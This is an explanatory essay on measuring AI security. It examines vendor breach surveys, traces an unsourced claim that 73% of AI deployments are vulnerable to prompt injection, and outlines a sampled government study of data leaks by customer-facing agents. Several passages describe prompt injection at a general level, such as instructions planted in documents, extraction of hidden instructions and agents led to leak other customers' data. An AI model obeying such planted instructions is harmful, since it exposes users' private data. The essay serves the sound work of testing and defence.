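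The 2026 announcement doesn't give the overall share of organisations that reported an AI breach, but it says 31% didn't know whether they had had one in the past 12 months (which it describes as "over a third"). At most 69% can therefore have answered yes, which is lower than the 74% of the year before. HiddenLayer may have left the figure out because it sells protection against AI breaches and a fall would have been awkward to announce, but a change in the question could also explain the omission. The sample size is also unclear, because the announcement gives 250 respondents while HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), the page for the full report, credits "500+ security professionals".

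HiddenLayer's and IBM's figures can't both describe organisations in general. IBM's 2025 study covers nearly the same months as HiddenLayer's 74% figure, and its sample should contain more AI breaches than usual because it includes only organisations that had been breached. Yet the organisations in IBM's study that reported an AI incident, reported a shadow AI incident or were unsure about either add up to only 52%, even assuming that none falls into more than one group.

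The mix of respondents probably explains part of this result. In HiddenLayer's 2025 survey, 89% of the IT leaders said most or all of their AI models in production were critical to their success, so these were heavy users of AI. People who worry about AI security may also have been more willing to take part, though HiddenLayer didn't say in its 2025 and 2026 announcements how it found its respondents.

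Different meanings of "breach" may explain the rest of the difference. HiddenLayer's respondents most often named malware in models from public repositories as the source (45%). Suppose a company downloads an infected model, finds the malware in a routine scan and deletes the file. A manager could reasonably report this to HiddenLayer as an AI breach, but IBM wouldn't count it because no records were at risk. The two announcements don't give the wording of the question, so it's impossible to tell how many of the 74% were cases like this.

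### Near misses and incidents nobody noticed

*Report Connects AI Security Confidence, Likelihood of Breach* describes a survey by FusionAuth, which sells login software. In the survey, 65% of respondents had a confirmed "AI identity-related security incident" within a year, another 23% had a near miss and 12% had neither. The headline figure could therefore be 65% or 88%, depending on whether near misses are counted.

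Other surveys combine the categories from the start. *Internal AI systems emerge as top breach risk* (Mitchell, 2026) covers a survey by the network security company ExtraHop of more than 1,800 security and IT leaders at organisations with over 1,000 employees. In it, 85% reported security incidents, data exposures or near misses. Organisations of that size have many systems and many people who can make mistakes, so most of them are likely to have at least a near miss in a year.

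FusionAuth's three categories add up to 100%, so no respondents are recorded as not knowing. That is hard to believe when 31% of HiddenLayer's respondents in 2026 didn't know whether they had had a breach. An IT manager may see no sign that a hidden instruction made an agent forward a few emails, and respondents who don't know but have to choose between "yes", "nearly" and "no" will guess.

FusionAuth also found that the organisations that felt most prepared reported the most incidents, which it described as counterintuitive. Overconfidence could explain this, but so could closer monitoring. Organisations that monitor their AI systems closely will both feel prepared and detect more incidents, so we would expect this pattern even if preparation works. Surveys that rank industries or countries by reported incidents have the same problem, since those with the best monitoring can appear to have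 the most incidents.

### Small samples and false answers

Many of these surveys have only about 100 respondents. HackerOne surveyed 111 security leaders in 2026, and 70% of them said that confirmed flaws were arriving faster than their teams could fix them. Even for a random sample, the margin of error would be almost nine percentage points (a range of about 61% to 79%), so a change of five points from one year to the next would be weak evidence of a real change. HackerOne also warns that its 2026 sample is not directly comparable with earlier ones.

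HackerOne was less careful in its 2025 report. Of the 99 customers it surveyed, 78% said they had become more concerned about AI risks over the past year. The report compares this with the 48% who had ranked generative AI among their top security risks a year earlier, and presents the difference as a shift in opinion. But the two figures come from different questions. A customer could have become more worried while ranking AI as a top risk in both years or in neither.

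*Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, explains how a single false answer can distort a survey's estimate of the money people lose to cybercrime. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people and scales the result up to a population of 200 million, so each respondent represents 200,000 people. One person who claims to have lost $50,000 then adds $10 billion to the national estimate. If the claim is false, no other answer can cancel it, because nobody can report a negative loss. Florêncio and Herley found evidence that one or two answers accounted for most of the total in some published estimates.

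A few extreme values can distort average breach costs. IBM reduces this distortion by excluding very small and very large breaches, but its averages then don't reflect the worst cases.

Extreme answers are less of a problem for yes-or-no questions, since one false "yes" among 1,000 respondents adds only a tenth of a percentage point. But many small mistakes can inflate the result, as false alarms do with a scanner. Suppose 2% of organisations have had an AI breach and all of them report it, but 5% of the others wrongly say yes because they misread the question, remember something from two years ago or count an attack that failed. The survey's estimate will be 6.9%, and about seven in ten of the "yes" answers will be false. Even if none of the real victims reported a breach, the estimate would still be 4.9%, more than twice the true rate.

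Surveys can detect such mistakes by including an impossible attack. In a 2022 survey of practitioners, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* included, among descriptions of real attacks, altering training data "to delete an untrained model", which isn't possible. If 5% of respondents to a breach survey reported an impossible attack, an analyst would know that a 7% rate for a real one was mostly noise. Vendors could add such a question at almost no cost.

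### What random sampling fixes

Government surveys can use better samples. The UK's Cyber Security Breaches Survey draws a random sample of businesses and charities, so it can estimate a national rate with a meaningful margin of error. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) quotes the survey's 2025 finding that 43% of businesses and 30% of charities had identified a cyber security breach or attack in the past 12 months. By the survey's estimate, the 43% represents about 612,000 businesses, which implies a total of roughly 1.4 million.

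The same paper cites a figure from Sophos that ransomware hit about 57% of small and medium-sized companies in a year. This is higher than the UK's figure for attacks of all kinds. The two figures may cover different countries and company sizes, and the smallest firms, which make up most of the UK's businesses, presumably have fewer attacks. Still, a policymaker who relied on the vendor's figure would have a very different picture of the typical British company from one who relied on the UK's.

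The UK's 43% figure includes phishing emails, so it doesn't measure successful attacks. The rate had fallen from the year before because fewer micro and small businesses identified phishing, which could mean they received fewer such emails or recognised fewer of them. The figure also covers all kinds of computer systems, so it can't be used as a rate for AI.

Adding a question about AI breaches to a survey like this would give the breach rate a proper denominator. But if such breaches are rare, a few wrong answers could inflate the rate a lot, so the survey should also ask about an impossible attack to estimate how often respondents report attacks that didn't happen.

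## Commercial interest and figures that cannot be traced

According to a widely repeated statistic, 73% of production AI deployments (systems that people use for real work) are vulnerable to prompt injection. Security companies, statistics websites and at least one article by an AI agent repeat it, but they disagree about who measured it. It appears to be the prevalence figure that contests, scans and surveys have failed to provide.

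### Looking for the source

The earliest dated page found in a search is Orchestrator Dev's *The Hidden Attack Surface* (10 January 2026), which gives the figure without a source. Some undated pages could be older.

Many pages credit OWASP with the 73% figure. According to Vectra AI's *Prompt injection explained*, OWASP found prompt injection in "over 73%" of production deployments "assessed during security audits". PurpleSec's *How LLMs Are Being Exploited* names OWASP's 2025 list of risks as the source. But OWASP published that list in November 2024 and based it on practitioners' judgement. Its entry on prompt injection describes the attack, countermeasures and example scenarios, and contains no audit results. Hive Security credits OWASP with a figure for deployments "assessed in 2025", which is too late for a list from 2024. The AI agent's article credits OWASP's 2026 list, which can't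 be the origin either, because Infosecurity Magazine dates it to 4 August 2026, almost seven months after Orchestrator Dev's page.

Other pages credit Cisco, which sells network equipment and security products. SoftwareSeni's *Prompt injection in production* attributes the 73% to a Cisco audit, and AI for Orgs' *AI Security Threat Report* (2026) attributes it to Cisco's *State of AI Security 2026*. In its announcement of that report, Cisco (2026) cites survey findings that 83% of organisations had planned to deploy AI agents and 29% felt ready to do so securely. The 73% is not in the announcement or on the product page, Cisco's *The State of AI Security* (2026), though the full report could still contain it.

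A hasty writer or a language model could have credited the 73% to Cisco by mistake, because Cisco's 83% and 29% come directly after it on Vectra AI's page. Vectra AI doesn't seem to have checked the page closely either, since a table captioned as a list of critical prompt injection CVEs contains figures on ransomware victims and payments.

Obsidian Security's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Agents* also credits OWASP for almost the same sentence as the one on Vectra AI's page, but has "consistently" in place of the number. Obsidian may have removed the number from an earlier version, or another writer may have added it to Obsidian's sentence. Archived copies of the page might show which.

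### A laboratory result with nearly the same number

The 73% could also come from an experiment. Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025), in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested assistants that look up documents before they answer a question. They planted instructions in the documents and ran 847 test cases on seven models. Without defences, 73.2% of the attacks succeeded. The rate fell to 8.7% with a filter on the documents, clearer boundaries between instructions and data, and a check on the answers.

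The 73.2% is an attack success rate, meaning the share of attacks that succeeded. The experiment did not test any company's deployed product. All seven models were vulnerable, with success rates from 61.4% for Claude 2.1 to 82.3% for Mistral 7B, so the share of vulnerable systems would be 100%. The models were also old. All seven, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, date from 2023.

Several details fit a mix-up between the two figures. "Over 73%" is a natural way to round 73.2%, the attack is the same, and the paper appeared in November 2025, about two months before Orchestrator Dev's page. But the paper doesn't mention security audits of production deployments, so someone would have had to add that detail. Elad (2026), in *Prompt Injection Statistics 2026*, and SoftwareSeni both list 73% and 73.2% as separate findings, but this is weak evidence against a mix-up because both could have copied the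 73% from a page that already contained the mistake.

The mix-up is therefore plausible but unproven. A page from before November 2025 that contains the 73% figure would practically rule it out. There is also no proof that anyone invented the figure. A security firm may have audited its clients' assistants, found that 73% were vulnerable and mentioned it in a talk or a sales document that is no longer online. The public pages don't identify an auditor, the number of systems or the test.

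### What repetition removes

Even an accurate statistic can become misleading as people repeat it. Suppose a consultancy tests 30 customer-service chatbots in spring 2025, all from clients who asked for a test. It tries 500 times to make each chatbot reveal its hidden instructions, and 22 of the 30 do so at least once. The consultancy correctly reports that 73% of the chatbots it tested leaked their instructions.

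A blogger shortens this to "73% of AI systems assessed in audits had prompt injection vulnerabilities", omitting that there were only 30 chatbots. Even if the consultancy had drawn them at random, the margin of error would run from roughly 55% to 87%. The next writer drops "assessed in audits", so the figure seems to cover every AI system. Another changes "had vulnerabilities" to "are exploitable", although leaked instructions may be harmless. By 2026 the figure appears in the present tense, though some clients had fixed their chatbots a year earlier.

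The real 73% figure has changed in similar ways. Vectra AI gives it as "over 73%", but Prem AI's *Prompt Injection Attacks in 2025* gives it as "73%". Hive Security describes the vulnerabilities as "exploitable", and Orchestrator Dev applies the figure to production systems in general. SoftwareSeni adds that Cisco found the weaknesses "regardless of model type", and AI for Orgs puts the figure under a "High Confidence" label.

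Elad's page gives several versions of the figure. One entry says 73% of AI systems assessed in audits, without a source. A later entry says 73% of audited production deployments and attributes the figure to Cisco. The FAQ puts it at "around 70% to 75%" of tested systems. SQ Magazine, which published the page, says an editor reviewed and fact-checked it.

AppSec Santa's *AI Security Statistics 2026* then cites SQ Magazine for the 73%, even though AppSec Santa promises to leave out any statistic it can't trace to a primary source. A reader who checks the citation will find the number on SQ Magazine's page and may not look for a primary source.

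Secondary sources can drop a figure's date or definition even when the original is easy to find. Cisco announced that, at the start of 2025, 83% of organisations planned to deploy AI agents, but Vectra AI and Prem AI both write in the present tense that 83% "plan to deploy" them. SoftwareSeni reports that IBM puts the average cost of an AI breach at $4.88 million, but that was IBM's 2024 average for data breaches of every kind. AppSec Santa describes a rise in AI's share of all CVEs from 3.87% to 4.42% as a 34.6% increase. The share rose by about 14%, while the number of AI entries that Girnus and colleagues counted grew by 34.6%.

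Language models probably speed this up. A model that writes an article from search results will find several pages that give the 73% figure and may treat that as confirmation, although pages that copy each other provide no more evidence than one page. Vectra AI, Prem AI and Hive Security all pair the 73% with the claim that 34.7% of organisations have dedicated defences. Three independent researchers would be unlikely to choose the same two figures.

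### What commercial interest does to the evidence

Some of the companies that repeat the 73% figure would benefit if readers believed it. Vectra AI sells threat detection, and Prem AI's article ends by recommending custom model training. But commercial interest can't be the whole explanation, because AppSec Santa describes itself as independent of all vendors and repeats the figure too.

A company with something to sell can distort the evidence without making a false statement, because it decides which results to publish and whose systems to observe. It could also commit fraud by making up a result, but tracing the 73% figure turned up no evidence of that.

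Suppose a vendor tests assistants in ten industries, 50 in each, and exactly half of all assistants in every industry are vulnerable. The rates in the ten samples will differ by chance, and the highest will be about 61% on average. If the vendor publishes only the highest rate, it will correctly describe the 50 assistants tested but overstate the rate for that industry by an average of about 11 percentage points. This can happen without the vendor intending it, because journalists are most likely to print the most alarming result.

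The best-known study of which victims security firms cover is about attacks on people and organisations, not weaknesses in AI systems. *A Tale of Two Cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2021) examined about 700 public threat reports from roughly a decade, 629 of them by commercial firms. Only 82 of the commercial reports (13%) discussed an attack on civil society, such as activists, journalists or charities, and only 22 (3.5%) made one their main subject. The paper concludes that firms concentrate on sophisticated attacks against prominent victims and neglect groups that can't pay for expensive protection. It argues that the reports serve as advertising as well as intelligence.

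The 13% doesn't prove neglect by itself, because nobody knows what share of all attacks hit civil society, and the true share could also be 13%. The study therefore also traced how firms and independent researchers had reported on particular operations against civil society. Deibert directs the Citizen Lab, a university group that investigates such attacks, so the independent reports in the comparison have their own strong focus on civil society. The study is still good evidence that commercial reports are a poor sample of victims, even if every report is accurate.

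The same selection probably affects AI figures. A school that runs a cheap homework assistant is unlikely to buy a scan from a cloud security company, so its assistant won't appear in that company's data. The school's assistant could be less secure than a bank's because nobody maintains it, or harder to abuse because it has access to almost nothing. The data could therefore overstate how common some vulnerabilities are and understate others.

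Commercial interests can still be involved when the credited source is a non-profit such as OWASP. Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* discloses that the company is a Gold Sponsor of OWASP's generative AI project. The sponsorship isn't evidence that Trend Micro influenced the list, but companies that sell protection against the listed risks benefit from the list's popularity.

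### Why vendor data is still worth having

Vendors can see much that nobody else can. Woo describes data from more than 1,200 organisations' systems on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds. An academic would need permission from each organisation to collect the same data. If policymakers ignored everything from companies with something to sell, they would lose most of the evidence on what organisations run.

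Some vendors also explain their methods well. In the Cisco report *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested leading closed models with both single prompts and longer conversations. They found that the two methods ranked the models differently, and they warn against relying on single-prompt success rates alone. Cisco benefits if customers worry about AI models, but other researchers can repeat a test like this to check the ranking.

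Detailed reports can look worse than vague ones because readers can find their mistakes. Girnus and colleagues published enough yearly figures for a reader to notice that the "sustained acceleration" they described was a slowdown. The 73% figure comes with no calculation, so readers cannot check it for arithmetic errors. The number of known errors in a report is therefore a poor guide to its reliability.

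Vendors can also repeat other people's figures carefully. Aona AI, which sells AI monitoring, notes beside IBM's $4.44 million average breach cost that the figure covers all types of breach, not just those involving AI. The same one-sentence note would have prevented SoftwareSeni's mistake.

Commercial interest can also make figures too low. Clients often forbid security testers to disclose results, and clients with embarrassing results have the most reason to do so. Suppose a firm tests 100 assistants and finds 80 vulnerable. The owners of 60 vulnerable assistants and 5 of the others refuse publication. The firm can then publish results for 35 assistants, 20 of which are vulnerable, so the published rate is 57% instead of 80%.

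AI developers have a similar incentive when they report on their own models, since a low attack success rate helps to sell a model. A developer could get a lower rate without misreporting any result by choosing a weak attacker, a small number of attempts or an old set of attacks. Claude Opus 5, for example, looked secure against Gray Swan's older automated attacker and very weak against the stronger one. Anthropic published both results, but a company could publish only the first without saying anything false.

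### A ten-minute check

A reader can't repeat an audit in ten minutes, but can usually find out whether one took place.

1. Open the document that the page credits and search it for the number. If that document credits another one, open that too, and continue until you reach whoever collected the data.
2. Compare the dates. A list from 2024 can't contain audits from 2025, and a report from August can't be the source of a claim from January.
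3. Write the figure as a fraction, such as "22 of 30 chatbots". If you can't fill in the bottom number and say what it counts, the figure has lost its denominator.
4. Find out how the publisher chose the cases and what counted as vulnerable. "Clients who asked for a test" and "revealed its hidden instructions" would be enough.
5. Check what the publisher sells and whether the figure helps to sell it. This doesn't change the grade, but a figure that suits its publisher deserves a closer look at step 4.

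A figure is traceable if its citations lead to the original publisher, and the publisher gives the number, denominator, date and definition. It is partly traceable if the original publisher gives the number but leaves out one or more of the others. It is untraceable if the credited document doesn't contain the number, or if the citations end at a page that gives no source.

| Claim | What the check finds | Grade |
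|---|---|---|
| 73.2% of test attacks succeeded | Ramakrishnan and Balaji give the number of test cases, the models and the criteria for success | traceable |
| AI's share of CVEs rose 34.6% | Girnus and colleagues give 34.6% as the growth in the number of entries | traceable, but misquoted |
| Kaspersky recorded 935 AI vulnerabilities in one quarter | Kaspersky names its databases but not its rule for what counts as an AI tool | partly traceable |
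| 73% of production AI deployments are vulnerable to prompt injection | OWASP's 2025 list and Cisco's public pages lack the number, and no page identifies the audits | untraceable |

The grade covers only where a figure comes from. IBM's 13% is traceable, but it is wrong as a rate for all organisations because IBM studied only those that had suffered a data breach. An untraceable figure may still be close to the truth. If Cisco's full report turns out to contain the 73%, or an auditor publishes the results behind it, the figure will deserve a better grade.

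## Sampling, definitions and denominators that would give usable rates

The 73% figure isn't based on any published audit, but a government could commission a study that produces a reliable figure of the same kind. For example, it might want to know what share of the country's customer-facing AI agents would give a customer's private data to an outsider. These agents might track parcels for a shop or reschedule appointments for a dentist.

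### Defining the rate before the test

A survey needs the same choices about success, goals and conditions as a red-team test, which Chouldechova and colleagues call a "probabilistic threat model". It also needs a unit, a population, a date and a rule for turning many attempts into one result. The government could choose the following:

| Choice | Model study |
|---|---|
| Unit | one agent, as one business has set it up for its customers |
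| Population | all such agents that businesses in the country offer |
| Attacker | a person with an ordinary customer account and public information |
| Goals | another customer's address (50 messages) and latest order (50 messages) |
| Attempt budget | 100 messages within three days |
| Success | the agent reveals either item to the attacker |
| Result for each agent | vulnerable if at least one message succeeds |
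| Date | 1 to 14 March 2027 |

The unit matters because many businesses buy their agent from the same supplier. If forty shops use one supplier's product, each with its own customer records and settings, the study counts forty agents because each shop could leak its own data, whereas a study of the supplier's code would count one. *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents find flaws in mobile apps, shows how much the unit can change a total. It lists 76 test configurations that it could link to a vulnerability, 19 vulnerabilities that agents recovered, and 23 previously unreported findings. Anyone who quotes one of these numbers as "flaws found" has to specify what it counts.

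The rate also depends on which agents are counted. An agent that only answers questions about opening hours can't leak a customer's address. If 40% of agents can read customer records and a quarter of those leak them, the rate is 10% among all agents but 25% among those with access. The study should publish both figures, because the first describes the country's agents as a whole and the second is more useful to a business about to connect its agent to a customer database.

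A precise definition can still measure the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a test that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as unsafe, which is clear but has nothing to do with safety. Counting address leaks is closer to what the government cares about, though it leaves out other harms, such as an agent that cancels a stranger's order.

### Finding the agents

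No country appears to keep a full register of AI systems. A business can build an agent in an afternoon on a model it rents over the internet, without telling anyone. Model suppliers usually keep their customer lists confidential, and no supplier knows its rivals' customers. An automated search of websites would find many chat windows but miss agents that customers reach only after logging in, which are the most likely to handle private data.

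The government can get around this by sampling businesses instead of agents. Statistical offices keep registers of businesses, and researchers can draw a random sample from one. They then visit each sampled business's website, ask the business whether it has a customer-facing agent, and list the agents they find. If 2% of businesses have an agent, a sample of 20,000 would yield about 400 agents.

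Large businesses probably have agents more often than small ones, so it makes sense to sample them more heavily and then weight each business by the inverse of its chance of selection. A business with a one in ten chance counts as ten businesses. If a business has three agents, the researchers can pick one at random and triple its weight. A sample drawn from the business register will still miss foreign companies that serve the country's customers without registering there, and businesses that opened after the register's last update.

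### Consent and refusals

Researchers need permission to attack someone else's system, and some owners will refuse. Suppose researchers sample 600 agents, the owners of 385 agree, and 77 of those 385 leak data. The leak rate among the tested agents is 20%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points.

The 215 refusals create much more uncertainty than that. If none of the refusers' agents leak, the rate for all 600 is 77 ÷ 600, or 13%. If all of them do, it is (77 + 215) ÷ 600, or 49%. Neither extreme is likely, but a moderate difference would also change the rate. If the refusers' agents are twice as likely to leak as the tested agents, the rate for all 600 is about 27%.

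A bigger sample of, say, 6,000 agents wouldn't narrow the range from 13% to 49% if the same proportion of owners refused. Money is better spent on persuading reluctant owners, for example by offering them a free security report. The researchers can also compare refusers with participants on characteristics known for both groups, such as industry, size and agent supplier.

### Running the test

To avoid exposing real people, each participating business creates two fictitious customers in its live system. The tester gets the login for one of them and tries to make the agent reveal the other's address or latest order, both of which contain an invented word that appears nowhere else. If the word appears in a reply, the data leaked. This check needs no AI judge and produces almost no false alarms. It could miss a reply that describes the order without repeating the word, so a person should read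 a random sample of the conversations.

Owners should know that a test will take place within a few weeks, but not the exact day or the wording of the attacks, because they could use those details to block the messages just for the test. If an agent locks the tester out after ten of a hundred messages, the other ninety count as failed attacks, because the lockout is part of the system's defence.

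The testers should record which message produced the first leak. They can then report the share of agents that leak within one, ten or 100 messages, which makes the result easier to compare with other studies.

Some agents that hold out for 100 messages would fail against a better attacker. The study can estimate how many by giving a stronger team a week with each of 50 agents, drawn at random from the 308 that held. If that team gets data from 5 of the 50, about 31 of the 308 would probably fail in the same way, and the rate among participants would rise from 20% to about 28%. The study should report both rates, because they describe attackers of different strength. If a test also produces false alarms, the correction for sensitivity and false positives applies.

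### How many agents to test

For a simple random sample, the number of agents needed for a given margin of error at 95% confidence is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin²

Here p is the true rate. Nobody knows it in advance, so researchers usually assume 50%, which requires the largest sample. For a margin of five percentage points, the formula gives 3.8416 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 384.2, or 385 agents after rounding up. Halving the margin to 2.5 points requires four times as many agents, about 1,540.

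A sample of 385 is enough whether the country has ten thousand agents or ten million. The required sample is much smaller only when the population is small, for example 278 for a country with 1,000 agents.

Comparing industries or tracking changes over time requires a larger sample. If 30 of the 385 agents belong to banks, the margin of error for banks is up to 18 percentage points, so a ranking of industries from this sample would mostly reflect chance. If two yearly surveys cover 385 agents each, the difference between them has a margin of about seven points, because both surveys contain sampling error. Unequal weights widen all these margins somewhat.

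The formula stops working well when failures are very rare. Suppose none of the agents leak. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ n

If 385 agents are tested and none leak, the true rate could still be as high as 0.8%. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, a government would need to test about 3,000 agents and find no leaks.

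Testers who find no errors in a system can still estimate an upper limit on the chance that the next input will trigger one. *STADS* (2018) applies a method from ecology to fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it breaks. An ecologist who has seen 1,000 animals, 50 of them each the only one seen of its species, can estimate the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species as 50 ÷ 1,000, or 5%. In fuzzing, the "species" are kinds of program behaviour. A first error would be a new kind of behaviour, so its chance can't be higher than the chance of seeing any new behaviour. Testers can use this limit to decide when more of the same inputs aren't worth running, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who thinks of a different kind of input.

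### Agents that fail together

Agents built on the same model share that model's weaknesses, and some attacks in Gray Swan's second contest worked across models. According to *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary of the contest by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way around.

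Suppose researchers don't have a business register, so they choose eight models and test 50 applications built on each. Statisticians measure how much the applications within a group resemble each other with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if sharing a model makes no difference and 1 if all applications on a model fail or hold together. The design effect is the factor by which this resemblance multiplies the variance of the estimate. With m applications per model, it is:

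design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the 400 applications provide as much information as 400 ÷ 10.8, or about 37, independent ones. The margin of error is then 16 points instead of five. Testing more applications on the same eight models barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent applications can't exceed 8 ÷ 0.2 = 40. If at least 80 models are in use, testing five applications on each of 80 would provide as much information as about 222 independent ones.

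The 0.2 is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. With a correlation of 0.05, the 400 applications would be equivalent to 116 independent ones. Researchers can estimate the correlation from their own results, but eight models are too few to do this well.

This penalty doesn't apply to every study. If the government draws agents at random from the whole country and only wants the share that leak in March 2027, the ordinary margin of error applies, even if most of the agents use the same three models, because the random draw represents those models in the right proportions. The penalty does apply if someone uses the result to predict how agents on next year's models will behave, because the study contains evidence about only three models.

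NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, makes a similar distinction for AI benchmarks. It separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the larger set of similar questions. The second has wider confidence intervals because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of that larger set. Two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the larger set, so evaluators have to decide which accuracy they want to estimate before they calculate an interval.

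### Estimating the flaws nobody found

The survey would show how many agents leak, but the owner of a leaking agent will also want to know how many flaws it has. The overlap method that can estimate unrecorded incidents works here too. Suppose two teams search the same agent separately. One finds 40 flaws and the other finds 30, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it found 30% of all flaws, the total is:

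40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The teams found 58 different flaws between them (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 remain. Statisticians often use a version by Douglas Chapman that corrects for small numbers, (41 × 31 ÷ 13) − 1, which gives 97. The 95% interval is wide, from about 65 to 129.

Software engineers have used such estimates since at least 1992, when Stephen Eick and colleagues applied them to inspections of software designs. But two teams with the same tools and training are not independent, and neither are two incident databases compiled from the same newspapers. If the agent had another 200 flaws that the teams' shared tool couldn't detect, the teams would still report 40, 30 and 12, and the estimate would still be 100, although the true number would be 300.

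A test on code with known vulnerabilities shows how large this error can be. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) gave ten AI models the code of eight open-source projects and counted how many of 95 known vulnerabilities each model rediscovered. The models were small or inexpensive, and the test told them which files to examine. Each model had a briefing on the code and four passes, and found between 38 and 65 of the vulnerabilities. All ten models found the same 21 vulnerabilities and missed the same 11.

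If the models' successes had been independent, the expected number of flaws found by all ten would have been about 0.2, and the expected number missed by all ten about 0.03. The actual numbers were 21 and 11, because some flaws are easy for every model and others are hard for every model. Eighteen of the 21 flaws that every model found were in JavaScript or PHP code, while nine of the 11 that every model missed were in C.

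The overlap method would have underestimated the number of flaws if applied to the two weakest models. They found 40 and 38 flaws, including the 21 that every model found, so they had at least 21 in common. The method would therefore have estimated a total of at most 40 × 38 ÷ 21, or about 72, when there were 95. The shortfall is probably larger in practice, because AISLE's AI tool had originally found all 95 flaws, so the test excluded any that no AI tool can find.

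*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) reached a similar result on a different problem. Theodoro replayed the actions of AI agents and interrupted two logging systems at the same moment, so that both missed many of the same actions. A separate program kept the true count. Estimates from the overlap of the two logs averaged 54 actions too low, and their 95% intervals contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. When Theodoro instead compared the logs with the final state of the database and the outgoing messages, which the interruption didn't affect, the intervals contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs.

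Security teams should choose searchers who are likely to miss different things. A team that reads the code and a team that attacks the running agent from outside are a better pair than two teams using the same scanner. Readers can't tell from the estimate alone whether the teams were likely to miss the same things, so the report has to describe how each team worked.

Mistakes in matching flaws usually raise the estimate. If the two teams describe four of their 12 shared flaws so differently that nobody notices the matches, the overlap falls to eight and the estimate rises to 150. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the same problem in ecologists' genetic samples, where an error in reading an animal's genes creates a "ghost" that nobody catches again, which inflates the population estimate. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain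 in Information Systems* (2023) rejects the overlap method for fuzzing results because it is often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause and because the searches aren't independent.

A safer check is to plant flaws, which *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) mentions as another approach. If a team finds 12 of 20 planted flaws, its sensitivity to them is 60%. If it also finds 30 real flaws, the estimated total is about 50 real flaws. This works only if the planted flaws are about as hard to find as the real ones, but people tend to plant the kinds they already know.

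### How often people find the same flaw

Records of duplicate reports might provide the overlap without further data collection. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, collected more than 2,600 vulnerabilities from Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and found that 12.7% of them had at least two independent discoverers. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. Andy Ozment's earlier study of Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 found a rate of just under 8%.

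Herr and colleagues had to correct their first version, which relied on the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's bug database. Many of those duplicates came from Google's automated testing system or from the same person reporting a flaw twice. Removing such cases and adding newly accessible records lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

A low rediscovery rate doesn't prove that most flaws remain hidden. Developers fix a flaw after the first report, and then nobody else can find it in the current version. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure. An estimate of the total number of flaws based on overlap in bug bounty records would tend to be too high because of these fixes and too low because researchers share methods, and the net error is unknown. A proper test has to have two teams search a copy of the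 system that no customer uses, and leave the flaws unfixed until the second team has finished.

AI tools seem to be making rediscovery more common. Douglas Bagnall, a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs now arrive more than once (Bagnall, 2026, in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). The invalid reports, by contrast, were "all invalid in their own ways". Lang (2026), a Red Hat engineer, reported that independent groups using language models were finding the same flaws before the first report became public. Bagnall's estimate is an impression of one project, so it doesn't establish a rise from 12.7%, but one would expect similar tools to find similar flaws, given the HoF-Bench results.

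Models still differ in how often they find harder flaws. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models 18 attempts each to find six known flaws in systems software. GPT-5.5 succeeded five times, Claude Opus 4.7 once and Kimi K2 never. Much stronger models have come out since that test in May, but they will probably differ in the same way on even harder flaws. If so, duplicates will come mostly from easy flaws, and a high duplicate rate will show that easy flaws are running out, not that the system is nearly free of flaws.

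### Choosing the denominator

The government's study counts agents, but a rate can also use users, sessions, agent actions or attempts as its denominator.

| Denominator | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Systems | What share of agents need a fix? |
| Users | What share of people have data in an agent that leaks? |
| Sessions | How often does a conversation with an agent end in a leak? |
| Agent actions | How much risk does each extra task add? |
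| Attempts | How hard does an attacker have to work? |

Whether a rate counts systems or accounts can reverse a conclusion about which problem is bigger. Suppose a country has 9,900 small agents with 1,000 customer accounts each, and 100 large ones with a million each. If a fifth of the small agents leak and none of the large ones do, about 20% of systems are vulnerable but only 1.8% of accounts are at risk. If half of the large agents leak and none of the small ones do, 0.5% of systems are vulnerable and 45% of accounts are at risk. A ministry planning to send advice to businesses would see a bigger problem in the first case, while a data protection authority would see a far bigger one in the second.

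The choice of denominator should also affect how the sample is drawn. A simple random sample of 385 from these 10,000 agents would include about four of the large ones, far too few to estimate a rate for accounts. Testing all 100 large agents and a random 285 of the small ones would keep the sample at 385 and, with the right weights, give good estimates for both systems and accounts.

Rates per session or per action describe actual use, so they depend on how often attacks occur, and a vulnerable agent that nobody attacks does not raise them. They are suitable for tracking harm but not for finding weaknesses before criminals do. A rate per attempt, the usual result of a red-team test, is mainly useful for comparing defences under identical attacks.

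### Sampling use instead of systems

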